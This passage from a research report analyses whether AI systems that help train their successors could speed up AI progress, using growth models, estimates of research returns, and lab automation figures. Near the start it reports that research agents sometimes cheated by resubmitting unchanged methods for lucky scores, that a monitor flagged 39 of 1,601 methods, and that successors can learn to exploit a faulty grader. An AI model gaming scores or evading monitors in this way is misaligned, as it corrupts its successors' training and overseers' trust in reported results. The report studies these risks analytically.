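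This is probably the closest published case to the loop running on a full-size model, because one frozen model's files changed the weights of a more capable one within days. The result is less impressive than 65% against 72% suggests, for several reasons. Sonnet's search optimised for Petri scores and the final comparison also used them, which favours Sonnet's data. The checkpoint had already received some alignment-relevant training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive the long reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model goes through. The data was also meant to make Opus safer, not better at research, so even complete success would not have sped up the next turn of the loop. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had earlier built an agent that makes similar repairs with little human help.

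If a model writes a faulty grader, its successor learns to exploit the fault. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect when they scored one team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions in text a model reads. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two benchmarks the agents never saw, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. When the score combined several benchmarks, the gains did carry over to unseen tests, so a developer who hands this work to AI needs varied measures, ideally including some that the agents never see.

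The agents also cheated at times. A monitoring model flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, most of them because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. However, the count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and an undetected cheat would affect the successor's weights if it were used in training.

### Tools and instructions around the same weights

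OpenAI engineers used Codex to adapt the scaffolding for GPT-5.3-Codex, find bugs in how the scaffolding presented context to the model, and work out why the system rarely reused results it had already computed. Once engineers install such a fix, it benefits every running copy without changing the weights.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this surrounding structure matters by removing parts of their agents' setup while keeping Opus 4.8 as the model. With the shared forum, the agents closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 17.1% without it. In a second comparison, they closed 29.4% when they started from a literature review and 20.7% when they did not. Removing internet access had no detectable effect. Each condition was run only once, and the complete setup's score differed by about six points between the two comparisons, as much as the forum appeared to add. The forum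 and the literature review plausibly help, but the size of each effect is uncertain.

Programs that run models more efficiently have an effect similar to buying more chips. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and Google DeepMind reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one widely used kernel for running language models up to 32.5% faster. A company can use such gains to run more copies of its current model weeks or months before a better one is ready.

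Some researchers have built agents that rewrite their own scaffolding. *AI That Evolves Its Own Evolution* describes a design in which an agent edits the code it uses to solve tasks, while a fixed program written by people governs how it proposes the edits. In a newer design, the agent can edit that program too, and so change its own method of improvement. Performance could still have a ceiling, because the same frozen weights choose every edit. The article argues that there is no ceiling because the agent's code can express any computable program, but the agent may not be able to find a better program even if one exists. The agent could in principle write a program that trains a new model, but the improvement would then come from retraining.

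Tools and notes usually pass to the next model without training, much as Mistral Large could use rules that Claude Sonnet 5 had saved. They may need adjustment, as OpenAI's scaffolding did, and a more capable model may no longer need some of them.

### What a 20% saving buys

Google's 1% is the only one of these savings that a developer measured on the full training of a leading model. OpenAI's debugging also applied to such a run, but there is no figure for what it saved. Cutting the cost of a run by 20% would take about 22 separate savings of 1%. Still, suppose an agent finds a new recipe that does the same training with 20% less computation.

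A developer can use a 20% cut in the compute needed to train a model either to finish sooner or to train a more capable model. A run that used to take 100 days now takes 80 days to produce the same model. If the developer keeps the run at 100 days, it achieves what would have taken 125 days with the old recipe, because 100 divided by 0.8 is 125. The 20% cut is therefore equivalent to a 25% rise in effective training compute.

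To follow the two choices further, some more assumptions are necessary, all of them invented for illustration:

- The training chips handle one run at a time, and the next run starts as soon as the last one ends. Each model starts work on the day its run ends, on other chips.
- Model *n* does 100 units of research a month. With the old recipe, each model would do 1.5 times as much as the one before, thanks to other improvements.
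- A model with 25% more effective training compute does 10% more research.

| | Old recipe | New recipe, shorter run | New recipe, same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model *n*+1 starts work | day 100 | day 80 | day 100 |
| Its research per month | 150 | 150 | 165 |
| Model *n*+2 starts work | day 200 | day 160 | day 200 |
| Its research per month | 225 | 225 | 248 |
| Total research by day 200 | 833 | 967 | 883 |

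The shorter run appears to do much better. By day 200 it has brought in model *n*+2 forty days early, and the total is 16% above that of the old recipe, compared with 6% for the longer run. The 20% saving comes from a one-time improvement, but it shortens every later run too, so the lead in days grows with each generation.

Most of that advantage comes from assuming that each model is 1.5 times as productive as the last, however little time has passed between them. The other improvements come from research, and 80 days of research will usually yield fewer of them than 100. If they arrive at a steady rate, so that 100 days bring a factor of 1.5 and 80 days only about 1.38, the shorter run gives 891 units by day 200 and the longer one gives 883. By day 300, the longer run is slightly ahead.

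## Does progress still accelerate when every gain has to wait for a training run?

The example of the 20% saving assumed that each model does 1.5 times as much research as the one before. That ratio may shrink with each generation until research stops speeding up, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more work. The wait for training adds a separate problem, and its effect is easiest to judge after working out what would happen without it.

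### A growing workforce and harder problems

Eth and Davidson imagine a laboratory whose chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. In this toy model, a paper's only effect is to reduce the computing power a researcher needs, so with enough papers the same chips can run two researchers, then four, and so on. Suppose the first doubling takes two papers, and each later doubling takes three times as many as the one before. One researcher writes the first two papers in two months. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

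Now suppose that every doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before it. The times are 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, so any number of doublings takes less than eight months in total. This would make software infinitely good after eight months, which is impossible, so some assumption must fail before then. Until it does, progress keeps speeding up.

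In the borderline case, the number of papers needed doubles each time, as the workforce does. Every doubling then takes two months, so software grows at a steady exponential rate.

Eth and Davidson express all this in one number, the returns to software research, or *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Write *S* for the level of software and *R* for all the research done so far, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start. Then *S = R^r*. A doubling of *S* means that the same chips produce twice as much research, whether because they run twice as many copies of the model or because each copy is that much better at the work. The condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

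1. Research accumulates in proportion to the labour available, and labour is proportional to software, so *dR/dt = c·S* for some constant *c*.
2. Because *S = R^r*, software's percentage growth rate is *r* times that of cumulative research. It is therefore *r·c·S/R*.
3. *R* equals *S^(1/r)*, so the growth rate of software is *r·c·S^(1 − 1/r)*.

The exponent, 1 − 1/*r*, is positive only if *r* is greater than 1, in which case the growth rate of software rises as software improves. If *r* equals 1, the growth rate is constant, and if *r* is less than 1, it falls.

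By the same formula, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/*r*), so the pace of progress doubles after 1/(1 − 1/*r*) software doublings. That is five doublings with *r* = 1.25 and two with *r* = 2. The number of doublings needed can approach one but not fall below it, and it reaches one only if research never gets harder.

Software progress that fizzles out can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson suppose that software doubles in one month when AI first takes over all of AI research. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare this very roughly with the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If *r* is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, so the four doublings after the first take about 19, 12,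 8 and 5 days.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson's crudest estimate uses the median improvement on large problems across many kinds of algorithm, which was about 28% a year. The numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so *r* would be around 4. Eth and Davidson advise particular caution about this figure because a count of programmers is a poor measure of research on algorithms.

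Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields, which Eth and Davidson report:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by how little data it needs | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 |

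Image recognition is probably the most relevant to today's AI, because it relies on neural networks and the estimate concerns computing rather than data. An *r* of 1.4 means that the pace doubles every three and a half software doublings. But Epoch's 90% range runs from 0.8, at which progress fizzles out, to 2.4, at which the pace doubles in fewer than two software doublings. Epoch measured effort by the number of people publishing in the field, which misses any change in the average researcher's ability over the decade. The estimate also concerns the computing needed to train a model, whereas the toy model concerns the computing needed to run one.

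Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these figures leave out. Better scaffolding and post-training multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might increase *r* by up to a factor of two. Some improvements let a model do new things, not just the same things with less compute, which might double *r* again. With both adjustments, their best guess is between about 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains all came while computing power was growing fast. Each new scale of hardware may have made more easy ideas available, which would not happen in a software-only intelligence explosion.

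At the bottom of this final range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top, about 71% as long. The adjustments are also judgments rather than measurements. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI can do all of AI research and that society does not interfere, and they were reluctant to publish even that estimate. Their evidence does not establish whether the true value is above or below 1, and the arguments about retraining matter only if it is above.

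### Six doublings instead of five

In the growth model, a discovery raises research labour the moment someone makes it. For a frozen model, this is roughly true of better scaffolding, but better training methods add nothing to research labour until a new model is ready. Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) divides each cycle into two steps, in which the developer first improves the software and then retrains the model. To double the pace of the cycle, the developer has to halve the time each step takes.

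Davidson's central estimate is that it takes about five software doublings to double the pace of research, which matches *r* = 1.25. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. The developer uses those five doublings to train more capable models, which halve the length of the research step. The training step stays the same length, because the developer puts more effective compute into each run instead of shortening it. Halving the training step takes a sixth doubling, which the developer uses to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles every six software doublings instead of every five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

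By the same reasoning, retraining always adds one to the number of software doublings needed for the pace of progress to double. If that number was finite without retraining, it is still finite with it, so software progress that would have accelerated still does, and the threshold stays at *r* = 1. The extra doubling matters more when the number is small. In Davidson's very aggressive case, the number rises from one to two once he includes retraining.

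He works out only the cases of five and one. The other rows of the table apply his rule to other values of *r*. The last two columns show how long the growth model takes to reach infinity if the first software doubling takes one month.

| *r* | Doublings of software per doubling of pace, without retraining | With retraining | Months to infinity, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
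| 1.1 | 11 | 12 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No rise in difficulty | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Retraining adds about 1.4 months in every row, which is a larger share of the total time when the explosion is faster. The need to retrain is therefore a much better argument against a takeoff within weeks than against one within a year or two. The last row is also hard to believe because it requires that good ideas never become harder to find.

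Davidson calls his analysis a rough note, and two of its assumptions affect the result in opposite directions. He assumes that research stops while a model trains, but the old model keeps working during the run, so he overestimates the delay. He also assumes that developers can split training across enough chips to finish it quickly. If they can't, he says, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

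That second assumption may not hold. Training updates the model's weights many times, and each update starts from the result of the last. A method that reduces the computation in each update shortens the run only if the chips can then get through the updates faster, and the time they spend exchanging data limits how much faster they can go. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit when the model practises on tasks that take hours, because extra chips allow more attempts at once but don't make any single attempt shorter.

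The argument also depends on developers shortening their runs early enough. Under the one-in-six rule, cutting a run from 100 days to 12.5 takes 18 software doublings, which make the software about 260,000 times as good. Runs would therefore still be long early in an explosion unless developers put more of their gains into speed. This is why Davidson's spreadsheet version, in which full automation arrives suddenly while runs still take 100 days, gives a slowdown of about threefold instead of 20%.

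Eth and Davidson suggest a more generous split. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the length of a run to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. They also show that if each run takes a fixed fraction *k* of the time of the one before, an unlimited number of runs takes only 1/(1 − *k*) times as long as the first. With a two-month first run, the total is 20 months when *k* is 0.9 and eight months when *k* is 0.75. They caution that *r* must stay above 1 while the runs get shorter, and that using gains for speed might make this impossible.

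### If the wait never gets shorter

The calculations below assume that developers cannot shorten the cycle at all. They were derived for this report from the growth model and are not a published result.

In the simplest version, a laboratory starts with one unit of past research and a first model that does one unit of research per retraining cycle. At the end of each cycle, a new model trained with everything found so far takes over, and its research output is proportional to the level of software at that point. Output stays flat within a cycle because the model is frozen. The table shows how much software improves over each cycle.

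| Cycle | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 times | 2 times | 2.38 times |
| 2 | 1.65 | 2 | 2.66 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 2 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 2 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.47 | 2 | 4.52 |
| 6 | 1.43 | 2 | 5.95 |

Whether the ratio between generations shrinks, holds or grows therefore still depends on whether *r* is below, at or above 1. With *r* = 1.25, progress speeds up even though no model learns on the job and no cycle gets shorter. But waiting for each training run makes the gains much smaller. After four cycles, software in the last column is about 70 times as good as at the start. If each discovery took effect at once, the same formula with the same numbers would reach infinity at that point.

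In practice a developer may start new runs before the old ones have finished. A smoother version of the calculation therefore supposes that runs start all the time and that every improvement takes *τ* months to reach a working model. Research labour today then depends on the level of software *τ* months ago. At *r* = 1, where software would grow at a steady rate *a* if there were no wait, the equation becomes *dS/dt = a·S(t − τ)*. If software grows steadily at some rate *g*, its level *τ* months ago was lower than today's by the factor *e^(−gτ)*. The growth rate must therefore satisfy

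*g = a·e^(−gτ)*

If *a* is 1 per month, software doubles every 21 days without a wait. With a wait of one month, *g* is about 0.57 and software doubles every 37 days. With three months, *g* is about 0.35 and the doubling time is 60 days, and with six months it is 88 days. Tripling the wait from one month to three lowers growth by only 38%, because when software grows more slowly, a three-month-old method is less out of date.

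If *r* is greater than 1, progress speeds up, but it can't become infinite in a finite time. During the first *τ* months, all the labour comes from software that existed at the start, so the laboratory does a finite amount of research. Labour over the next *τ* months depends on that research, so it is also finite, and the same holds for every later period.

Software nevertheless grows faster than any exponential. Research labour rises as the *r*-th power of past research, so if software grew at a constant rate, labour would grow faster than the total research done so far. That would push the growth rate up, so the rate cannot stay constant. Once software is far above its starting level, each wait of *τ* months multiplies the number of doublings achieved so far by up to *r*. Software can reach infinity in a finite time only if the cycles themselves shrink, as they do in Eth and Davidson's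 example with *k*.

Improvements that need no training are an exception because they take effect almost at once. If better scaffolding, instructions and running efficiency had returns above 1 by themselves, the formula would reach infinity even if all other improvements had a fixed wait. This condition is hard to meet because such improvements are only part of software progress.

It matters little in practice whether progress reaches infinity or only grows faster than any exponential, since physical limits would intervene either way. The length of the cycle matters far more. At *r* = 1.25, six cycles make software about 1,900 times as good, which takes a year and a half if each cycle lasts three months and six years if each lasts a year.

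### What a delay changes

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, analyses a more general model with a built-in delay. The model covers the people, AI models and computers that together produce the next AI system. The delay is the time between an improvement in capability and the resulting rise in research productivity, so it includes testing and deployment as well as training.

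Burtsev asks what happens to a small extra gain in capability, such as a lucky discovery. Its effect can grow from one development cycle to the next or die away. The outcome depends on a quantity that Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number, which works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

*R_AI = χ·a/σ*

Here *a* (a different quantity from the growth rate above) measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. *σ* measures how quickly research gets harder as capability advances. *χ* is the share of the potential gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. Extra gains grow if *R_AI* is greater than 1 and shrink if it is less.

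In the growth model, labour rises in step with software, so *a* is 1, and *σ* works out as 1/*r*. *R_AI* is therefore *r* if every gain reaches the next model, and *χ·r* if only a share *χ* does. With *r* = 1.25, losing a fifth of each gain brings *R_AI* down to the threshold. On these numbers, the gains lost in retraining could matter more than the time retraining takes.

Burtsev proves that small gains grow when *R_AI* is above 1 and fade when it is below, however long the delay. The delay does affect how fast they grow. Just above the threshold, a longer delay slows growth, so a system that has crossed it may at first look like one making ordinary progress. Further above, more chips, money or researchers speed up research, but they can't make an extra gain grow by more than a factor of *R_AI* per delay. With *R_AI* = 1.25, the gain takes at least 3.1 delays to double, which is about 19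 months if the delay is six months and about nine if it is three. This ceiling is the same as the one in the fixed-wait calculation, where each wait multiplies the number of doublings by at most *r*.

These proofs concern small departures from a given path, and Burtsev stresses that crossing the threshold does not imply endless growth. If a research approach has a limit, progress gets harder near it and *R_AI* falls towards zero, so the acceleration ends, though a new approach can restart it. Eth and Davidson similarly expect *r* to fall to zero at the physical limits of what a fixed stock of chips can do, but they see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability.

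Burtsev's main simulations use a half-year delay. Without feedback, human-level general AI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys, and superintelligence follows 72 years later. Weak feedback brings human-level AI 2.7 years sooner and superintelligence 22 years sooner, even though *R_AI* never exceeds the threshold of 1. With the strongest feedback, the gap between the two milestones shrinks from 72 years to 0.45 years.

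That gap is shorter than the delay, so progress made after reaching human-level AI has no time to feed back into research before superintelligence arrives, and the whole jump comes from gains made by earlier systems. This shows that a half-year wait does not rule out a very fast transition. It is weak evidence that one will happen, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes, and no direct measurements support that choice.

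A developer also learns from its competitors. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold together even when each is below it alone. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements passing between them add 0.4 in each direction, the combined number is 1.1 and extra gains grow. An estimate of *r* for one company may therefore understate the strength of the loop across the industry, particularly if companies publish their methods. However, the proof assumes no delay between the laboratories, and a company has to train a new model to use much of what it learns from a rival's paper.

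### Crowded research and scarce chips

The growth model also assumes that twice as much labour produces twice as much research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives a reason to doubt this. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, but a second copy of the same research result is mostly worthless. Extra labour therefore helps only if a laboratory can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results.

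The growth model can include this loss. If doubling the workforce multiplies research by *2^λ* instead of 2, progress accelerates only if *λ* times *r* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.25, each doubling of labour would have to multiply research output by at least 1.74. Estimates of *r* based on numbers of researchers already include crowding from when the workforce grew by modest steps, but AI could expand it a thousandfold within a few years. Copies of one model may also duplicate each other's ideas more than people do. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, took the same approach to sycophancy almost every time.

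A better-known objection is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and a software-only explosion would have to run them on a fixed stock of chips. Economists describe such limits with formulas in which labour can only partly replace equipment, and Epoch AI argued from an estimate for American manufacturing that this would soon stop an explosion. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that with this estimate even unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. He thinks the true ceiling is probably thirtyfold or higher, because more efficient software lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. He notes that experiments close to the size of the largest models became scarcer over the previous ten years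 without slowing progress, which is evidence against the view that only those experiments count. He puts the chance that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware at 10% to 40%. The objection remains serious, because he bases his ceiling mostly on finding lower ones implausible. But it applies equally to models that learn on the job, since they would need the same chips.

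## Is the feedback strong enough today?

The growth model in the last section starts with AI that does all AI research. Today's AI models do only part of it, so software that is twice as good does not double the research a laboratory gets done. Frozen models already help to build their successors, but it is still unclear how much each improvement speeds up research.

### Three links and a threshold

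In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which tests what leading AI models can do. The paper describes the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser makes a harvest 0.5% larger, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, so the strength of a whole loop is the product of the elasticities around it.

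The loop has three links:

- More research effort leads to more efficient training algorithms. The strength of this link is the return to research, which is the same quantity as *r*.
- More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models on the same chips.
- More capable models add to research effort.

If the product of the three links is greater than 1, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is below 1, the models still help, but progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people or chips. The growth model assumed that twice as much software means twice as much labour. This makes the product of the last two links 1, so the condition becomes *r* > 1.

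To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Staff at the leading companies and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year. The return is therefore about 1, which is on the borderline of being strong enough.

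They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, the score has risen by about seven points with each tripling of training compute. They assume that tripling the algorithms' efficiency has the same effect.

There is almost no evidence for the last link, from a higher index score to more research effort, so the paper works out how strong it would have to be. With a return of 1, tripling research effort triples efficiency, which adds seven points to the index. Those seven points would then have to triple research effort. The paper puts the first two links at 1 and 6.5, so the third must be at least 0.15 for the product to reach 1. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching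 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Estimates from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it made them less productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would less than double research effort, and the product of the three links is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

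### How easily the answer changes

METR published a short note on the paper as an unpolished update. In it, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call this calculation "very loose". They say the most uncertain link is the extent to which more capable models speed up algorithmic progress, and that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The other inputs are uncertain too. The first three rows of the table use published estimates of algorithmic progress, and the last is an invented case. All other steps follow the original calculation.

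| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain per point needed | Product of the three links at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.7 | 23% | 0.38 |

The tenfold figure is Anson Ho of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, which counts gains beyond pretraining. If it is right, and if those gains raise capability as much as extra training compute does, the loop has already passed the threshold. The last row shows how the feedback could instead be weaker. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If algorithmic progress has not sped up as much,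 the return to research is lower than 1. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because they thought compute for coding agents was still a small part of research spending.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last nine of the 16 points, the recent rate would be at the 15% threshold.

But the gain was probably less than fourfold. That figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll in which Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI at all. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside check on a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, cites research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers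 to such surveys. Technical workers whom METR surveyed reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The 16 points also come from a different model than the one in Anthropic's poll. If the gain was twofold, the average falls to about 4% per point.

The strength of the feedback can also be estimated without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of its budget that goes to an input shows how much its research depends on that input. For example, if running AI models takes 10% of the research budget, 1% more AI labour adds about 0.1% to research effort. An older estimate implies that one extra index point is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI models would therefore have to take up at least half of all research spending. No laboratory publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues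 think it is still small compared with spending on people and experiments. They also warn that the 15% to 30% estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks. Even so, this method supports their conclusion.

The calculation leaves out the effect of revenue. Better models bring in money to buy more chips, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model but do not estimate its strength, partly because they expect it to work more slowly.

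### What the laboratories count

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing its R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. The levels that matter most here are AL3 and AL4. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

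Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

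Anthropic did the rating itself, using its internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. No one outside the company can check the 26% figure. The rise over six months is better evidence than the figure itself, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

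Anthropic's statements about speed are much more modest. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a document about a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its August risk report, as described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI makes research inside the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude led a quarter of the work that same month. These are self-assessments too, but a company that sells AI has little commercial reason to understate how useful its product is.

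In *Research acceleration*, a post from 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that people direct and that can handle clearly specified research problems, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, someone had to step in at least once, so many tasks that would take a person several days probably needed help as well.

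Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, though an hour of agent time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's time. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more chips than in 2025. High-level planning was still a very small part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that overall progress will probably not keep pace with these measures.

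### Does the model choose well?

Anthropic has tried to measure judgment more directly. Its researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, such as following a false lead about why a training run kept crashing. They showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the person's choice. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

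Cunningham and colleagues list this result among the best evidence for an acceleration, but the 64% should be interpreted cautiously because Anthropic chose moments when the human went wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Each model was tested on the same moments, so the improvement between models still suggests that judgment gets better from one frozen model to the next, as coding did.

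The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues gives an outside view of the same skill, since it used no internal data. Its agents did all the engineering but chose their research directions badly. The study relied on human reviewers, which avoids the problem of AI grading AI, but two papers are too few to show how fast the weakness is shrinking.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) argues that benchmarks, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over. The measures it proposes include the share of research spending that goes to capital such as chips instead of people, which is close to the figure the budget calculation needs.

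### More automation at the same speed

The share of work that AI leads can rise without research getting any faster. Suppose a laboratory's staff complete 100 tasks a month, none of them led by AI. The laboratory then gets agents, which lead 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the original 100 are done no faster. Some AI-led work is certainly extra in this way. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of software errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not have happened without AI. The fixes may have been well worth making, but they probably did little to bring the next model closer.

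Even when AI takes over existing tasks, the rest of the work limits the gain. If Claude's 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude's help also made that 74% go 30% faster, research would go about 1.76 times as fast. Even these generous assumptions give less than a twofold gain, so Anthropic's automation index is consistent with its estimate of research speed.

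People have already become the slow part of some processes. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that human review of code has become a new bottleneck. Chips are another limit. Agents can write the code for ten times as many experiments, but a laboratory with the same chips can't run ten times as many of the same size. Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs.

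AI also helps more with some parts of training than others. It is best at work that a program can check, such as making existing code run faster, but some of that work has limited room for improvement. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts it is good at and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest. A measurement taken during a spurt could put the loop above the threshold even though it would soon fall below.

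Feedback could also be real without producing any visible acceleration. If the return to research is about 1, a laboratory has to triple its research effort every year to improve its algorithms threefold every year. So far, companies have done this by hiring people and buying chips. No company can triple its staff for long, so AI labour may increasingly have to supply the growth that hiring used to. Automation would then rise steeply while progress stayed at the same rate, but progress would slow down without it.

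The Capabilities Index is one way to check whether AI is already speeding up progress. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. By the same formula as before, these two trends should raise the index by about 16 to 18 points a year. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 was 16 points and took Anthropic more than a year, so growth in compute and the usual algorithmic progress are enough to explain it without an additional boost from AI. However, this comparison covers only one company's models, and there is little public data on training compute since 2024.

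Anthropic points to a different trend, in which the length of task that models can complete on their own has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. AI may not have caused this acceleration, because spending on chips and staff was rising steeply at the same time. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, progress would speed up even without the extra spending, but no company has held its spending fixed to test this.

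In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective training compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts are closer than they look, because a system could be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

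Better data would narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. For example, a laboratory could give a new model to some research teams, chosen at random, and leave the others with the previous one for a few months. It could then estimate directly how much the extra index points raise productivity, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues had to take from a staff poll.

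## How long does a cycle take, and how much does its length matter?

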